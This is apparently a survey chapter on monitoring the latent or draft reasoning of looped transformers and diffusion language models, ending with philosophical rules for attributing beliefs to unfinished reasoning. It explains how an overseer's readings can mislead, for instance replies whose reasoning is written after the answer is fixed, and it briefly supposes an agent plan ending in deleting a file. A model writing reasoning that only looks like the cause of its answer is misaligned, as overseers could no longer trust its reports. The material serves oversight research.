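Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that every pass ends at the same point in the network, so an overseer can read it without the approximation that a logit lens involves. But early passes may be hard to read if the model wasn't trained to produce an answer from them. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) compares matching models trained with and without a training signal at every pass. Stored facts were almost fully readable after the first pass in models with the signal, but took 2.0 to 6.8 passes to come close to their final readability in models without it. The two versions also used different output steps, so the signal may not account for the whole difference.

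Some looped models produce no such intermediate answer. The 20-billion-parameter model in *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs each layer twice before the next, so it goes through the whole stack only once. An overseer would need a lens to read its intermediate states, as with an ordinary transformer.

### A state that settles, alternates or cycles

Suppose the state is a single number, the input is x = 4, and

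f(z, x) = x + a(z − x).

The fixed point is 4, and a determines how each pass changes the distance from it. Each run in the table starts at z = 8.

| a | State before the first pass and after passes 1 to 5 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 6, 5, 4.5, 4.25, 4.125 | Settles from one side |
| −0.5 | 8, 2, 5, 3.5, 4.25, 3.875 | Alternates while settling |
| −1 | 8, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0 | Cycles for ever |

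If the model answers "yes" whenever z is above −1, its answer stays the same throughout all three runs, even though the state in the third run never settles. If it answers "yes" only when z is above 4.1, its answer in the first run changes at the sixth pass, when the state moves by just 0.06.

The size of the last step doesn't show how far the state still has to move, either. When a is 0.5, the remaining distance equals the last step, but when a is 0.99, it is 99 times the last step. An overseer could calculate an upper limit on the remaining movement if every pass were known to shrink the distance by at least some fixed factor, but there is no such guarantee for trained language models.

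### A settled loop can look restless

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran four looped models on 256 grade-school math problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its value after 128 passes. Huginn and two others quickly approached a fixed point, while Ouro kept drifting.

In the models that settled, each layer in the block had its own fixed point. Suppose a block has two layers, one that halves the state and one that adds 3. If the state starts at 6, it goes to 3, 6, 3, 6 and so on. An overseer who reads after every layer sees the state alternate between 3 and 6, while one who reads after every complete pass always sees 6.

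This probably explains part of an earlier puzzle from *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, in which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded Huginn's state after each of its four repeated layers and found that the rank of the final answer rose and fell in step with the layers. For an arithmetic question, decoding the state after the fourth layer with a logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while decoding it through the network's own closing layers gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the closing layers gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Comparing readings from different layers could therefore make a computation seem to be still changing after it has settled.

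Supplying the prompt at every pass helps a model settle. Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised networks, and every version without this feature was unstable. They also trained small models in which a number, ρ, set how much of the old state carried over to the next pass. The models' predictions stayed steady well beyond the number of passes used in training when ρ was 0.25, but when ρ was 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

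### What the passes contain

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives three examples from a model with four passes. For a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" is the top word after the first pass and remains so. For one about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, only words like "footwear" appear in the first pass, and "Italy" appears in the second. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appears from the second pass, but the answer settles only in the fourth.

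Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's passes agree with its final output better than written chains of thought do, and take this as evidence that the passes contain the reasoning behind the answer. But passes can also agree because the output is mostly settled before the later ones run. Olszowiec and colleagues tested eight looped models, and in six of them, including all four Ouro models, 76–89% of the tokens in the model's replies were already final after the first pass. In Huginn the figure was 33%, and it reached 90% only after 8 to 11 of 16 passes. Many tokens in a reply are easy to predict from the words before them, so these figures don't measure how early a model settles the answer to a hard question.

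Lu and colleagues looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn, using 67 short calculations that the model answered correctly. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that worked in steps should favour 6 first and 7 later. Instead, both numbers rose quickly in the early passes, and the final answer generally ranked higher. The order did reverse at around the sixth pass in most examples, but they didn't explain why. Extra passes also helped much less than writing out the reasoning. On grade-school word problems without written working, Huginn's accuracy rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32. With a written chain of thought, it was at least 24.9%.

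In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped models on tasks where every intermediate step is known. In one task, the model starts at an entity and follows a list of relations from one entity to the next. A model that received its input at every pass kept the current entity at a fixed position, where a logit lens recovered it with perfect accuracy, even on chains longer than any in training. When the researchers replaced that state with one from another problem, the model usually applied its next relation to the new entity, so it was using the state that the lens decoded.

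However, Liang and colleagues also report that models sometimes reached the correct final answer without consistently representing the intermediate steps, because they could exploit shortcuts in the task. One task repeatedly multiplies a number by an input, adds 1 and takes a remainder. If an input is 0, the next result is 1 whatever came before, so a model could ignore all the earlier steps. An overseer who can't find the expected steps therefore shouldn't conclude that the answer is a guess.

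Information may also remain readable after the model has finished using it. In the relation-following model, each relation's state indicated whether the model had used that relation yet. Replacing the state of a relation the model was about to use with a version from after it had been used cut the rate of correct next steps to 9.4%. Adding back the direction that separates unused from used states restored the rate to 93.8%, without changing the relation itself.

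### Slow oscillations

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied puzzle-solving models whose states oscillate as they approach a solution. Near a fixed point, they split the state's remaining distance into an oscillating part, u, and the rest, e:

u(t+1) = S u(t),

e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t).

The matrices S and A describe how each part changes on its own, and B describes how the oscillation disturbs the rest. If u shrinks more slowly than e would by itself, it keeps disturbing e, which can then settle only as fast as u. For example, if e alone would shrink by 10% per pass and u shrinks by 2%, shrinking to 1% of the starting size takes about 44 passes at e's own rate and 228 at u's. If u alternates without shrinking, e ends up alternating forever too.

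They tested this in two models: the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), where the slow part flips back and forth, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), where it spirals. They took states close to a correct solution, removed the oscillating part once, and let the model continue as usual. The settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer applications in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM, about as much as the equations predicted, and the decoded solution stayed the same.

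Earlier in the computation, the oscillation seems to help. Halving the alternating part of every FPRM update, starting before the decoded solution had stabilised, lowered final accuracy by 5.9 percentage points. Removing a similar amount of movement in a direction that didn't oscillate lowered it by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Suppressing the oscillation only after the solution had stabilised did not lower accuracy.

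The evidence for the early effect is modest, because its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 13.1 points and overlaps the control's. The late result is also less informative than it looks, since "late" meant after the decoded solution had stopped changing in the undisturbed run. An overseer watching an oscillation live can't identify that point, and so cannot tell whether the oscillation is still contributing to the answer.

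A model's state can also settle when its answer is wrong. FPRM stops when its state has almost stopped moving, and on hard Sudoku puzzles it stopped with a wrong solution 8.9% of the time. Park and Rusch built a model whose state can rotate in certain ways without affecting the answer, and whose stopping rule ignores those rotations. It typically stopped after 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and only 0.1% of the solutions it stopped on were wrong. On 2% of the puzzles it hadn't stopped after 35,000 steps. On mazes, the two models made similar numbers of errors, and Park and Rusch's took slightly longer.

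### Moving states and changing answers

Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token's state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. By this test, the state settled for only 10–19% of tokens in the smaller base Ouro model, although most of the tokens it wrote were final after one pass. Huginn's state settled for at least 98% of tokens, but its leading token changed about 1.5 times on average. The test doesn't show whether those changes came before or after the state slowed down.

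Luo and Yu explain how an answer can stay the same while its scores keep moving (*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, 2026). Suppose option A scores 7 and option B scores 5, and either score could still move by 3. A cautious overseer would have to allow for A falling to 4 and B rising to 8. But if both scores rise by 3, A's lead doesn't change. In Huginn and Ouro, ignoring movement shared by all the options let Luo and Yu declare the answer safe earlier. When they also considered which way each rival moved and how far behind it was, they could declare it safe earlier still, by a further 22.5–34.4% of the total depth. They calculated this from completed runs, so an overseer can't apply it directly to a run in progress.

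A stable answer may still change later. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained models to follow a path around a ten-place cycle. In one model, the most common decoded position stayed the same for one pass, then moved seven places in the next.

Later passes can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a small looped model solved 62.2% of hard Sudoku puzzles at its best, but 58.1% when it ran four times as long. *SanSi* (2026) followed a looped decision model's answers to 9,645 questions through eight passes:

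| Answer over eight passes | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right at every pass | 46.7% |
| Wrong, then right for good | 20.0% |
| Right, then wrong for good | 6.5% |
| Moved between right and wrong more than once | 10.1% |
| Wrong at every pass | 16.7% |

For this reason, *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) distinguishes the pass at which an answer is first correct from the pass after which it stays correct, and only the second counts as commitment.

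### Signals for when to stop

Ouro has an *exit gate*, a small component that looks at the state after each pass t and gives a probability λ_t of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by pass n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ).

If the first three values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, this probability is 10% after one pass, 55% after two and 82% after three. A user who sets a threshold of 50% gets the answer from the second pass, while one who sets it at 80% gets the answer from the third.

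In the last stage of training, Zhu and colleagues taught the gate to judge whether an extra pass was worthwhile. For each pass, they measured I, the amount by which it reduced the prediction error (or zero if it didn't), and set the target probability of continuing to

σ(50(I − 0.005)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Like the one-step estimates in game search, the gate therefore looks only one pass ahead. The formula also makes the gate cautious. When I is zero, the target is still about 44%, so the gate never learns to be sure that it should stop.

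This may be one reason why Ouro's gate fires late. In runs extended to six passes, Olszowiec and colleagues found that it fired 3.2 to 4.1 passes after the leading token had become final. Firing late isn't necessarily a fault, since the base Ouro models predicted the words of a prompt best after three or four passes, though the versions tuned for reasoning usually predicted them best after one or two.

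An overseer should also check whether the model actually stops computing when it exits early. According to *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026), Ouro's released code runs every pass for every token and chooses the exit afterwards. The second-pass answer can therefore draw on earlier tokens that went through all four passes. A model that stopped after two passes on every token might answer differently.

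In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) compared learned gates with simpler rules. They note that a gate's probabilities usually also determine how much each pass counts during training, so the gate affects the quality of the answers it later chooses from. The table shows results for two models on an arithmetic task with up to six passes. The first was trained with a fixed weight for each pass, and the second with a learned gate.

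| Training | Stopping rule | Average passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Never stop early | 6.00 | 100.0% |
| Fixed weights | Stop when the answer is confident | 1.26 | 100.0% |
| Fixed weights | Stop when the state barely moves | 5.80 | 99.5% |
| Learned gate | Never stop early | 6.00 | 76.1% |
| Learned gate | Stop when the gate says so | 1.59 | 75.4% |

Training with the gate hurt the model's performance more than letting the gate stop it early, which did little harm. In the other model, waiting for the hidden state to stop changing saved almost none of the computation that an earlier stop could have saved.

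Movement was a more useful signal in Ouro. Popescu and colleagues tested two Ouro models on six benchmarks and used separate data to pick the best simple rule for each pair of model and benchmark. In 8 of the 12 cases that rule measured movement of the hidden state, and its accuracy was within two points of the gate's. An overseer who wants to use movement therefore has to measure how well it works in the particular model.

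### What the readout cannot see

A language model usually rescales its hidden state to a standard size before producing an answer, so the states (3, 4) and (300, 400), which point in the same direction, give the same answer. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) calls this a *readout blind spot*. Training at every pass corrects errors in the answer but gives no direct signal about the state's size, which still affects later passes.

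Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 million and 129 million parameters without controlling the size of the hidden state between passes. After four passes, the average size was about 39,000 in the smaller model and 56,000 in the larger. Resetting the size after each pass hardly changed the prediction error, so the growth contributed little to the prediction.

But the growth in the state's length made later passes less effective. If a pass adds 1 unit at right angles to a state of length 5, it turns the state by about 11 degrees. If the state has length 500, the same addition turns it by about a tenth of a degree. These models therefore gave nearly the same answers after one pass as after four. An overseer might mistake this for early agreement, when the later passes had largely lost the ability to change the answer. Penalising large states in training kept the length near 20, made the extra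 passes useful again and improved the predictions.

The blind spot can also make a finished computation look unfinished. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter looped model to follow chains of up to ten or more facts in an artificial world of 2,000. The correct answer usually became the top-scoring one in a single pass, when its margin over the next-best answer grew far more than at other passes. This was the first pass for one-step questions and typically the fourth for ten-step ones. The hidden state kept moving afterwards, but about 96% of that movement (measured by squared length) changed only the state's size, which had almost no effect on the scores.

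The output step never revealed the intermediate facts in this model, though Liang and colleagues could read them in one of theirs. Lam-Muir's single-author study used one small model, with a second training run from the same random seed as a check. One of the study's planned tests narrowly failed, and it didn't test stopping the model just before or after the jump. The finding may not carry over to larger models, but an overseer can run the same basic check on any of them by rescaling the state and seeing whether the answer's scores change.

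## Diffusion language models that revise a whole draft

A *diffusion language model* writes a reply by improving a complete draft over many steps. The drafts are in ordinary words, so an overseer can read a provisional answer at every step without a lens or a probe. The answer can change from draft to draft, as the hidden states of some looped models oscillate before settling.

### Filling in the blanks

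Most of these models start with the user's prompt followed by a fixed number of blank positions, called masks. At each step, the model predicts a token for every mask, using the prompt and any visible text on either side. It keeps a few of these predictions, usually the ones it is most confident in, and masks the rest again. In the standard version, kept tokens can't change, and the reply is finished when no masks are left.

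The model could keep all its predictions at once, but they might not fit together, because it predicts each one independently of the others. If a reply could begin with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the model might write "New Angeles". *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports how much accuracy falls when a model takes fewer steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, filled 256 positions on each problem. It solved 7.7% of the problems in 16 steps, 58.8% in 64 and 77.1% in 256.

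In an invented example, a model fills in four numbers for the earlier shop problem, where an $80 price rises by 25% and the new price then falls by 10%. It keeps one number per step.

| Step | Rise | New price | Discount | Answer | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 12 | 88 | Rise: 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 90 | New price: 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 | 8 | 90 | Discount: 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 8 | 92 | Answer: 92 |

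The right answer, 90, appears in the drafts at steps 2 and 3. At step 3, the model also takes 10% of the original price instead of the new one, and keeps the result. At step 4, the answer changes to fit this wrong discount. The change doesn't erase a number the model had kept, because 90 was only a prediction for a blank.

Each row gives an interrupted answer, and the overseer doesn't have to add text to get it, as they would in forced answering. The overseer can also see the model commit to an answer as it happens, because a standard model can't change its answer once it has kept every token of it.

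### Right answers that appear early

Li and colleagues recorded when LLaDA-8B's draft first contained the right answer to a GSM8K problem. They also tested a version with "Answer:" already written near the end of the blank space, followed by blanks for the answer.

| Which predictions the model keeps | Right by 25% of steps | Right by 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 7.9% | 24.2% |
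| Most confident, with "Answer:" | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The abstract's figure of up to 97% comes from keeping predictions at random, which is a less accurate way to run the model. In a comparison on GSM8K, the model solved 63.8% of problems this way and 71.3% when it kept its most confident predictions. The rows of the table also differ in the order in which the model could fill positions. When keeping the most confident predictions, it filled the text in blocks of 32 positions from left to right, so it usually reached the answer late. When keeping random ones, it could fill any position at any time.

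Li and colleagues used these early answers to stop the model sooner. At each step, their rule measures the gap between the scores of the top two candidates for each answer token and averages these gaps over the answer. If the average is large enough, the model stops and keeps the whole draft. On most tasks, the required average is 7.5 in the first third of the steps, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the last. For a single token, a gap of 7.5 makes the top candidate about 1,800 times as probable as the next, and a gap of 2.5 makes it about 12 times as probable.

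On GSM8K, with slightly stricter thresholds, LLaDA-8B stopped after an average of about 160 of 256 steps and solved 77.9% of the problems, compared with 77.1% when it ran all 256. The largest saving was on Sudoku, where stopping early cut Dream-7B's steps by a factor of 3.4 and left its accuracy at 89%. On a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, stopping early lowered LLaDA-8B's accuracy by 3.3 points.

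### Right answers that later drafts lose

*Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares how often LLaDA-8B's last draft was right with how often at least one of its drafts was right. The table gives results for 128-token replies written in 64 steps, on tasks including competition mathematics (MATH500), short arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) and a game of reaching a target number (Countdown). The last two columns give the results when the answer was chosen by a vote across drafts.

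| Test | Last draft right | Any draft right | Equal vote right | Late-weighted vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5% | 80.5% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| MATH500 | 27.4% | 40.2% | 26.6% | 28.4% |
| SVAMP | 84.0% | 91.3% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| Countdown | 20.3% | 28.1% | 22.7% | 25.0% |

One GSM8K problem asks for a lemonade stand's hourly profit, which is $2. At step 54, the draft correctly subtracted $2 of costs from $4 of revenue. By step 61, the costs in the working had become $3, though the answer was still $2. At step 62, the answer changed to $1 to match.

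The gap between the second and third columns overstates the model's knowledge, because some of the 64 drafts may be right by luck. On GSM8K, the gap shrank from 12.0 points to 2.1 when the model had room for 512 tokens, but it hardly changed on MATH500.

To measure how much a run's answer moves around, Wang and colleagues group drafts with the same answer and calculate

temporal semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

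where pₖ is the share of the drafts' total weight that goes to answer k. If every draft gives the same answer, the entropy is zero. In the shop example, with equal weights, the shares are 1/4 for 88, 1/2 for 90 and 1/4 for 92, so the entropy is about 1.04, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four drafts. Runs that ended with the right answer had lower entropy on average.

In the late-weighted vote, each draft counts for more than the one before it, and the last nine of 64 drafts hold about half the total weight. An answer that first appears at step 62 therefore loses to one that most earlier drafts agreed on, as in the lemonade stand example. This vote raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across the four tests and three reply lengths. Weighting all drafts equally lowered it by an average of 0.8 points, because early drafts are often wrong.

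### How both findings can hold

Li and colleagues calculated their early-answer percentages only from runs whose final output contained the right answer. The figures in *Time Is a Feature* imply that, out of 1,000 GSM8K questions, 685 end right, 120 are right at some step but end wrong, and 195 are never right. Li and colleagues' percentages leave out runs like those 120, so even if every run they counted had the right answer by the halfway point, other runs could still have reached the right answer and lost it.

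Li and colleagues also recorded the first right draft, so a run that went from right to wrong and back would still count as reaching the right answer early. An overseer in the middle of a run doesn't know how it will end. About 15% of the 805 questions with a right draft at some step ended wrong, and these made up 38% of the 315 questions that ended wrong.

Li and colleagues found that in runs that ended with a wrong answer, the answer usually changed for the last time in the final fifth of the steps. They see this as a safeguard, because an unstable answer is unlikely to trigger their stopping rule. This timing also fits the finding that models lose right answers late.

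### An answer older than its reasoning

A diffusion model can finalize its answer before writing the reasoning that appears above it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, call a reply answer-first if the model finalized the answer before it had finalized half of the reasoning. With 512 positions to fill on MATH500, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's replies were answer-first. The answer typically became final 23% of the way through the run, and the median reasoning token at 50%. With 1,024 positions, the model wrote hardly any of its reasoning after the answer. Dream-7B, which its developers adapted from an ordinary language model, wrote hardly any reasoning after the answer, however many positions it had to fill.

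To test whether keeping the answer early causes mistakes, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K problems into four-option questions with one blank reserved for the letter. They stopped the model from filling this blank until about halfway through generation. As a control, they held back a reasoning token that the model would normally have kept at about the same time as the letter.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
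|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

So the models lost some right answers by settling too soon. The reserved blank seems to have made them settle sooner, although the task was also different. LLaDA-8B typically filled the blank 2% of the way through, and Dream-7B less than 1% of the way through. The "Answer:" prompt that Li and colleagues added made the answer easier to find, but it may also have made the answer appear earlier.

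The model processes the whole question at every step, so an early answer isn't necessarily a guess. But if the model then writes reasoning to fit that answer, an overseer who reads the finished reply from top to bottom may think the reasoning produced the answer.

### Models that can change what they have kept

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a family of models that can edit text they have already generated. According to *Targeted Remasking* (2026), such a model replaces a token when it gives a different token a probability above a set threshold. It freezes each block of text once no masks are left and no more edits are due, so an overseer has to wait until then to treat an answer as final. *Targeted Remasking* proposes masking a doubtful token again instead of replacing it directly. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) lets the 16-billion-parameter version insert and delete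 tokens too.

Editing helps only if the model can find its mistakes. Standard training scores a model's predictions only at masked positions, so the model never learns to assign low confidence to wrong tokens that are already visible. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, changed one token in working programs so that they failed their tests. LLaDA-8B gave the wrong token its lowest confidence in only 17.8% of cases, and Dream-7B in only 9.4%. After one round of masking and refilling low-confidence tokens, Dream-7B had repaired 77.6% of the programs, but after four rounds only 73.2% worked, because it had also overwritten correct tokens. Training on visible errors made a smaller model better at finding and repairing them.

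The editor in LLaDA2.1 did learn from visible errors, but those errors were random, unlike the fluent mistakes it makes itself. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, reports that it sometimes reasons correctly but gets the last digit wrong, or corrects itself too much before a short factual answer. Training it on its own errors reduced both problems.

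Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, with 26 billion parameters, starts from random tokens instead of masks and can change any of them at every step. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues asked it how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. At step 3, its predictions were split between one-digit and two-digit answers, with 12 the leading two-digit candidate. At step 4, it favoured 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is right if 400 is excluded. In other runs, it kept an early wrong answer.

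An early draft can also contain intermediate work that isn't meant for the final answer. Engels and colleagues had the model continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a term ended in 3. In some successful runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". An overseer who treated that 3 as a forecast of the final text would be wrong.

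DiffusionGemma also passes a vector for each position from one step to the next, so the visible draft doesn't show all the information the model uses. When the researchers limited these vectors to tokens with a probability of at least 3%, the model did just as well on their benchmarks. Even at the first steps, more than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text.

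### Which draft to believe

The latest draft is normally the best guide to the final output because it reflects everything the model has kept so far, and at the last step it is the output. The most frequent draft can miss a late change. In the shop example, the most frequent draft gives 90, but the model outputs 92.

The best choice for finding the correct answer depends on when the model tends to be right. On SVAMP, where LLaDA-8B often has the right answer from the start, an equal vote beat the last draft by 3 points for short replies. On Sudoku, fewer than 5% of intermediate drafts were right, and even the late-weighted vote cut accuracy from the last draft's 5.5% to 2.8% for the longest replies, so the last draft is safer on problems like these. On most of the tests between these extremes, the late-weighted vote did slightly better than the equal vote or the last draft.

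Choosing the most confident draft would usually mean choosing a late one, since Wang and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty falls almost to zero by the end whether or not the answer is right. Confidence is more useful for deciding whether to trust an output. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well various signals rank outputs by quality, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. For LLaDA-1.5, the model's confidence in each token when it kept that token scored 0.33 on average over eight datasets. Counting how often predictions changed scored 0.17. One of the best methods that generate several complete replies and compare them scored 0.36, but it required far more computation.

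Early stability is better evidence that the model would give the same answer again than that the answer is correct. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) ran four models 20 times on each of 400 questions, which gave 1,600 pairs of model and question. In 419 pairs, the reply became permanent very early in a typical run, and in 418 of these the runs almost always agreed on an answer. That answer was wrong in 78 of the 418 pairs (19%), compared with 36% overall. So wrong answers are not always as unstable as Li and colleagues found on GSM8K. None of the four models can change a token once it has kept it, so the result may not hold for models that can.

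Training can also make stability less informative. Wang and colleagues rewarded LLaDA-8B for low entropy across its drafts, without using the correct answers. Its accuracy on Countdown rose by an average of 24.7 points, but its accuracy on Sudoku with the longest replies fell from 5.5% to 3.3%.

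## Rules for attributing a belief to unfinished reasoning

An overseer can have several sound readings of a running system that point to different answers. At sentence 13 of the chain about the binary digits of 66666, the model was rechecking its answer of 20 and would have given it if stopped, but in the invented figures, 85 of 100 continuations ended with the answer 19. More measurement would not settle which answer to call the model's belief, so the overseer needs a rule. The available rules lead to different reports of the same moment.

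| Rule | Report at sentence 13 |
|---|---|
| Attribute the interrupted answer | The model believes the answer is 20 |
| Attribute the expected conclusion | The model believes, with probability 0.85, that the answer is 19 |
| Attribute a provisional attitude | The model leans towards 20 for now and is checking it |
| Withhold belief until further conditions hold | The model has no belief about the answer yet |

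### The answer now or the answer later

Beliefs guide action, and a system stopped now would act on its interrupted answer. The Sokoban agent at the mouth of the corridor would push the wrong box if it got no more time. If an agent could act at any moment, its overseer has good reason to ask what it would do now.

In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel describes Una, a beginner in logic who has to say in a test whether a formula is a tautology (true whatever the truth values of its parts). She is 50% confident that it is at first, and 80% confident after writing out a truth table. She isn't sure she did the table correctly, so she begins a proof as a check, but time runs out and she writes "tautology". Her examiner learns what she would say under pressure, but can't conclude that she had made up her mind.

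Interrupting a system can also create the belief that the interruption seems to reveal. For example, a model stopped in the middle of a sum may give a subtotal as its answer. This is the main difficulty with the first rule, and it is worst for systems not designed to be interrupted.

An overseer who wants to prevent a future action may care more about the expected conclusion. If a plan is 85% likely to end in deleting a file, it matters little that the agent would do something harmless if stopped now. But a forecast can draw on knowledge that the system lacks. A teacher who watches a reliable pupil start dividing 1,035 by 23 can be nearly sure that the pupil will get 45, though the pupil doesn't believe this yet. Similarly, when an overseer runs copies of a model to the end, the copies do reasoning that the original has not done. Their conclusions show where the original's present state leads,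 but calling them its present beliefs treats that reasoning as already done.

### Staffel's transitional attitudes

Staffel herself holds that a reasoner in the middle of a problem has real but provisional opinions. In her main example, Manny has committed a murder and planted evidence against Fred. A detective called Fletcher inspects the evidence and becomes 90% confident that Fred did it. She then goes over the same evidence more carefully, notices that some of it doesn't fit, and lowers her confidence to 2%.

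Fletcher's 2% is a *terminal attitude*, which a reasoner reaches when she finishes evaluating how the evidence bears on a question. Her 90% was a *transitional attitude*, which a reasoner holds towards a possible answer before finishing. Una's 80% was also transitional, even though she acted on it. People usually keep terminal attitudes until they get new evidence or suspect a mistake, and they assert them, act on them and use them to revise their other opinions. They discard transitional attitudes as they reason further, and rarely act on them unless forced to. If asked for an opinion too early, they may prefer to say "I can't tell yet".

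Whether an opinion is final or transitional doesn't depend on how much evidence the reasoner has looked at. A less careful student might have planned to stop after the truth table, and for that student 80% would be the final opinion. Staffel also thinks that if someone settles on 70% and later reopens the question, they keep the same attitude, but it becomes transitional.

This makes the distinction harder for an overseer to apply. A probe that read Una's 80% perfectly would give the same output for the careless student, so the overseer also has to know what procedure the reasoner is following and whether it has finished. A language model's end-of-reasoning marker is fairly good evidence that it has finished. The halting guesser never finishes with a program that runs forever, so on Staffel's definition its "never halts" answer stays transitional forever, even though it is correct. An answer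 can also be transitional after its point of commitment if the model is still checking it.

A reasoner can settle one question while another is still open. Fletcher finds cigarette butts of Fred's brand at the scene, but they have filters, and she has only seen him smoke the filterless kind. Her confidence that Fred didn't drop them is terminal because it ends her reasoning about the butts, though she is still working out who the murderer is. Similarly, the model in the shop example had settled the raised price, $100, while the final price was still open. An overseer may therefore attribute some settled beliefs to an unfinished run, provided they match each belief to the question it answers.

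In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel describes two friends splitting a lunch bill. Claire correctly calculates that each owes $25, but Mallory gets $27. Once they compare answers, neither can treat their own as settled until they have redone the sum. Staffel argues that Claire's answer is no longer justified as a conclusion but can still be justified as a transitional attitude. For an overseer, this means that a model's conclusion may become provisional again if the model starts to recheck it, as the 20 did in the chain about 66666.

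### Whether an early mistake is a fault

Under standard theories of justification, whether a belief is justified depends on the person's total evidence. Fletcher's evidence pointed away from Fred from the start, so by this standard her 90% confidence in his guilt was never justified. Una also fails by the usual rules of probability, which require a probability of 1 for every logical truth. Staffel rejects both verdicts. It would have been irrational for Fletcher to think Fred innocent before she noticed anything wrong.

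She therefore proposes a separate standard, *pro tem* rationality (rationality for the time being). In *Suspension in Inquiry* (2024), Staffel says a transitional attitude meets this standard if the reasoner is using a permissible process to settle the question, and if the attitude suits both the evidence considered so far and the way the reasoner has considered it. Michele Palmira's *Provisional attitudes* illustrates this with a restaurant bill, where Sarah's confidence in the total is reasonable at each stage of her checking. She is 35% confident after adding the bill up in her head, 60% after getting the same total on paper, and 80% after confirming it on a calculator.

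By this standard, an overseer shouldn't treat a wrong answer partway through a chain as a fault or a sign of concealment. In the chain about 66666, the first estimate of 20 was sensible. But "permissible process" is hard to apply to a neural network, because the overseer may not know what process the network uses.

Some philosophers may doubt that a second standard is necessary and say instead that reasoning creates new evidence. On this view, Fletcher's initial evidence justified her 90%, and the larger body of evidence she had after noticing the discrepancies justified her 2%. Staffel replies that this leads to an infinite regress. To be justified in a conclusion, Fletcher must see that her evidence supports it. If seeing this adds to her evidence, she must also see that the enlarged evidence supports the conclusion, and so on.

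Brian Weatherson stops the regress by allowing people to make obvious inferences without further evidence, though they may need to establish an intermediate step before making a difficult one. Staffel answers that Fletcher might not need a difficult inference, because the conclusion might be obvious once she thinks of two facts at the same time.

The objection is stronger for a chain of thought, since every step a model writes becomes new input to it. Yet correct steps add nothing that the question didn't already imply. For example, 66666 in base 16 had 19 bits before the model wrote anything. An overseer can record what the text contains separately from what follows from it.

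"Provisional" also covers several attitudes that an overseer could confuse. Palmira compares Staffel's account with some rivals. For Sanford Goldberg, to *speculate* that something is true is to regard it as more likely than not, but not likely enough to believe. Zach Barnett objects that if one option has a probability of 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each, it seems wrong to say that the person holds the first as a view. The same caution applies when a probe gives the leading option of four a probability of 0.4. Palmira's own category is the *hypothesis*, a leaning towards an answer that directs further inquiry. It can be rational to hypothesise something that the present evidence doesn't support, if that is the best way to make progress. A model that writes "suppose the answer is 15" may be doing something similar. If so, an overseer who recorded its belief as 15 with low confidence would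 misdescribe it.

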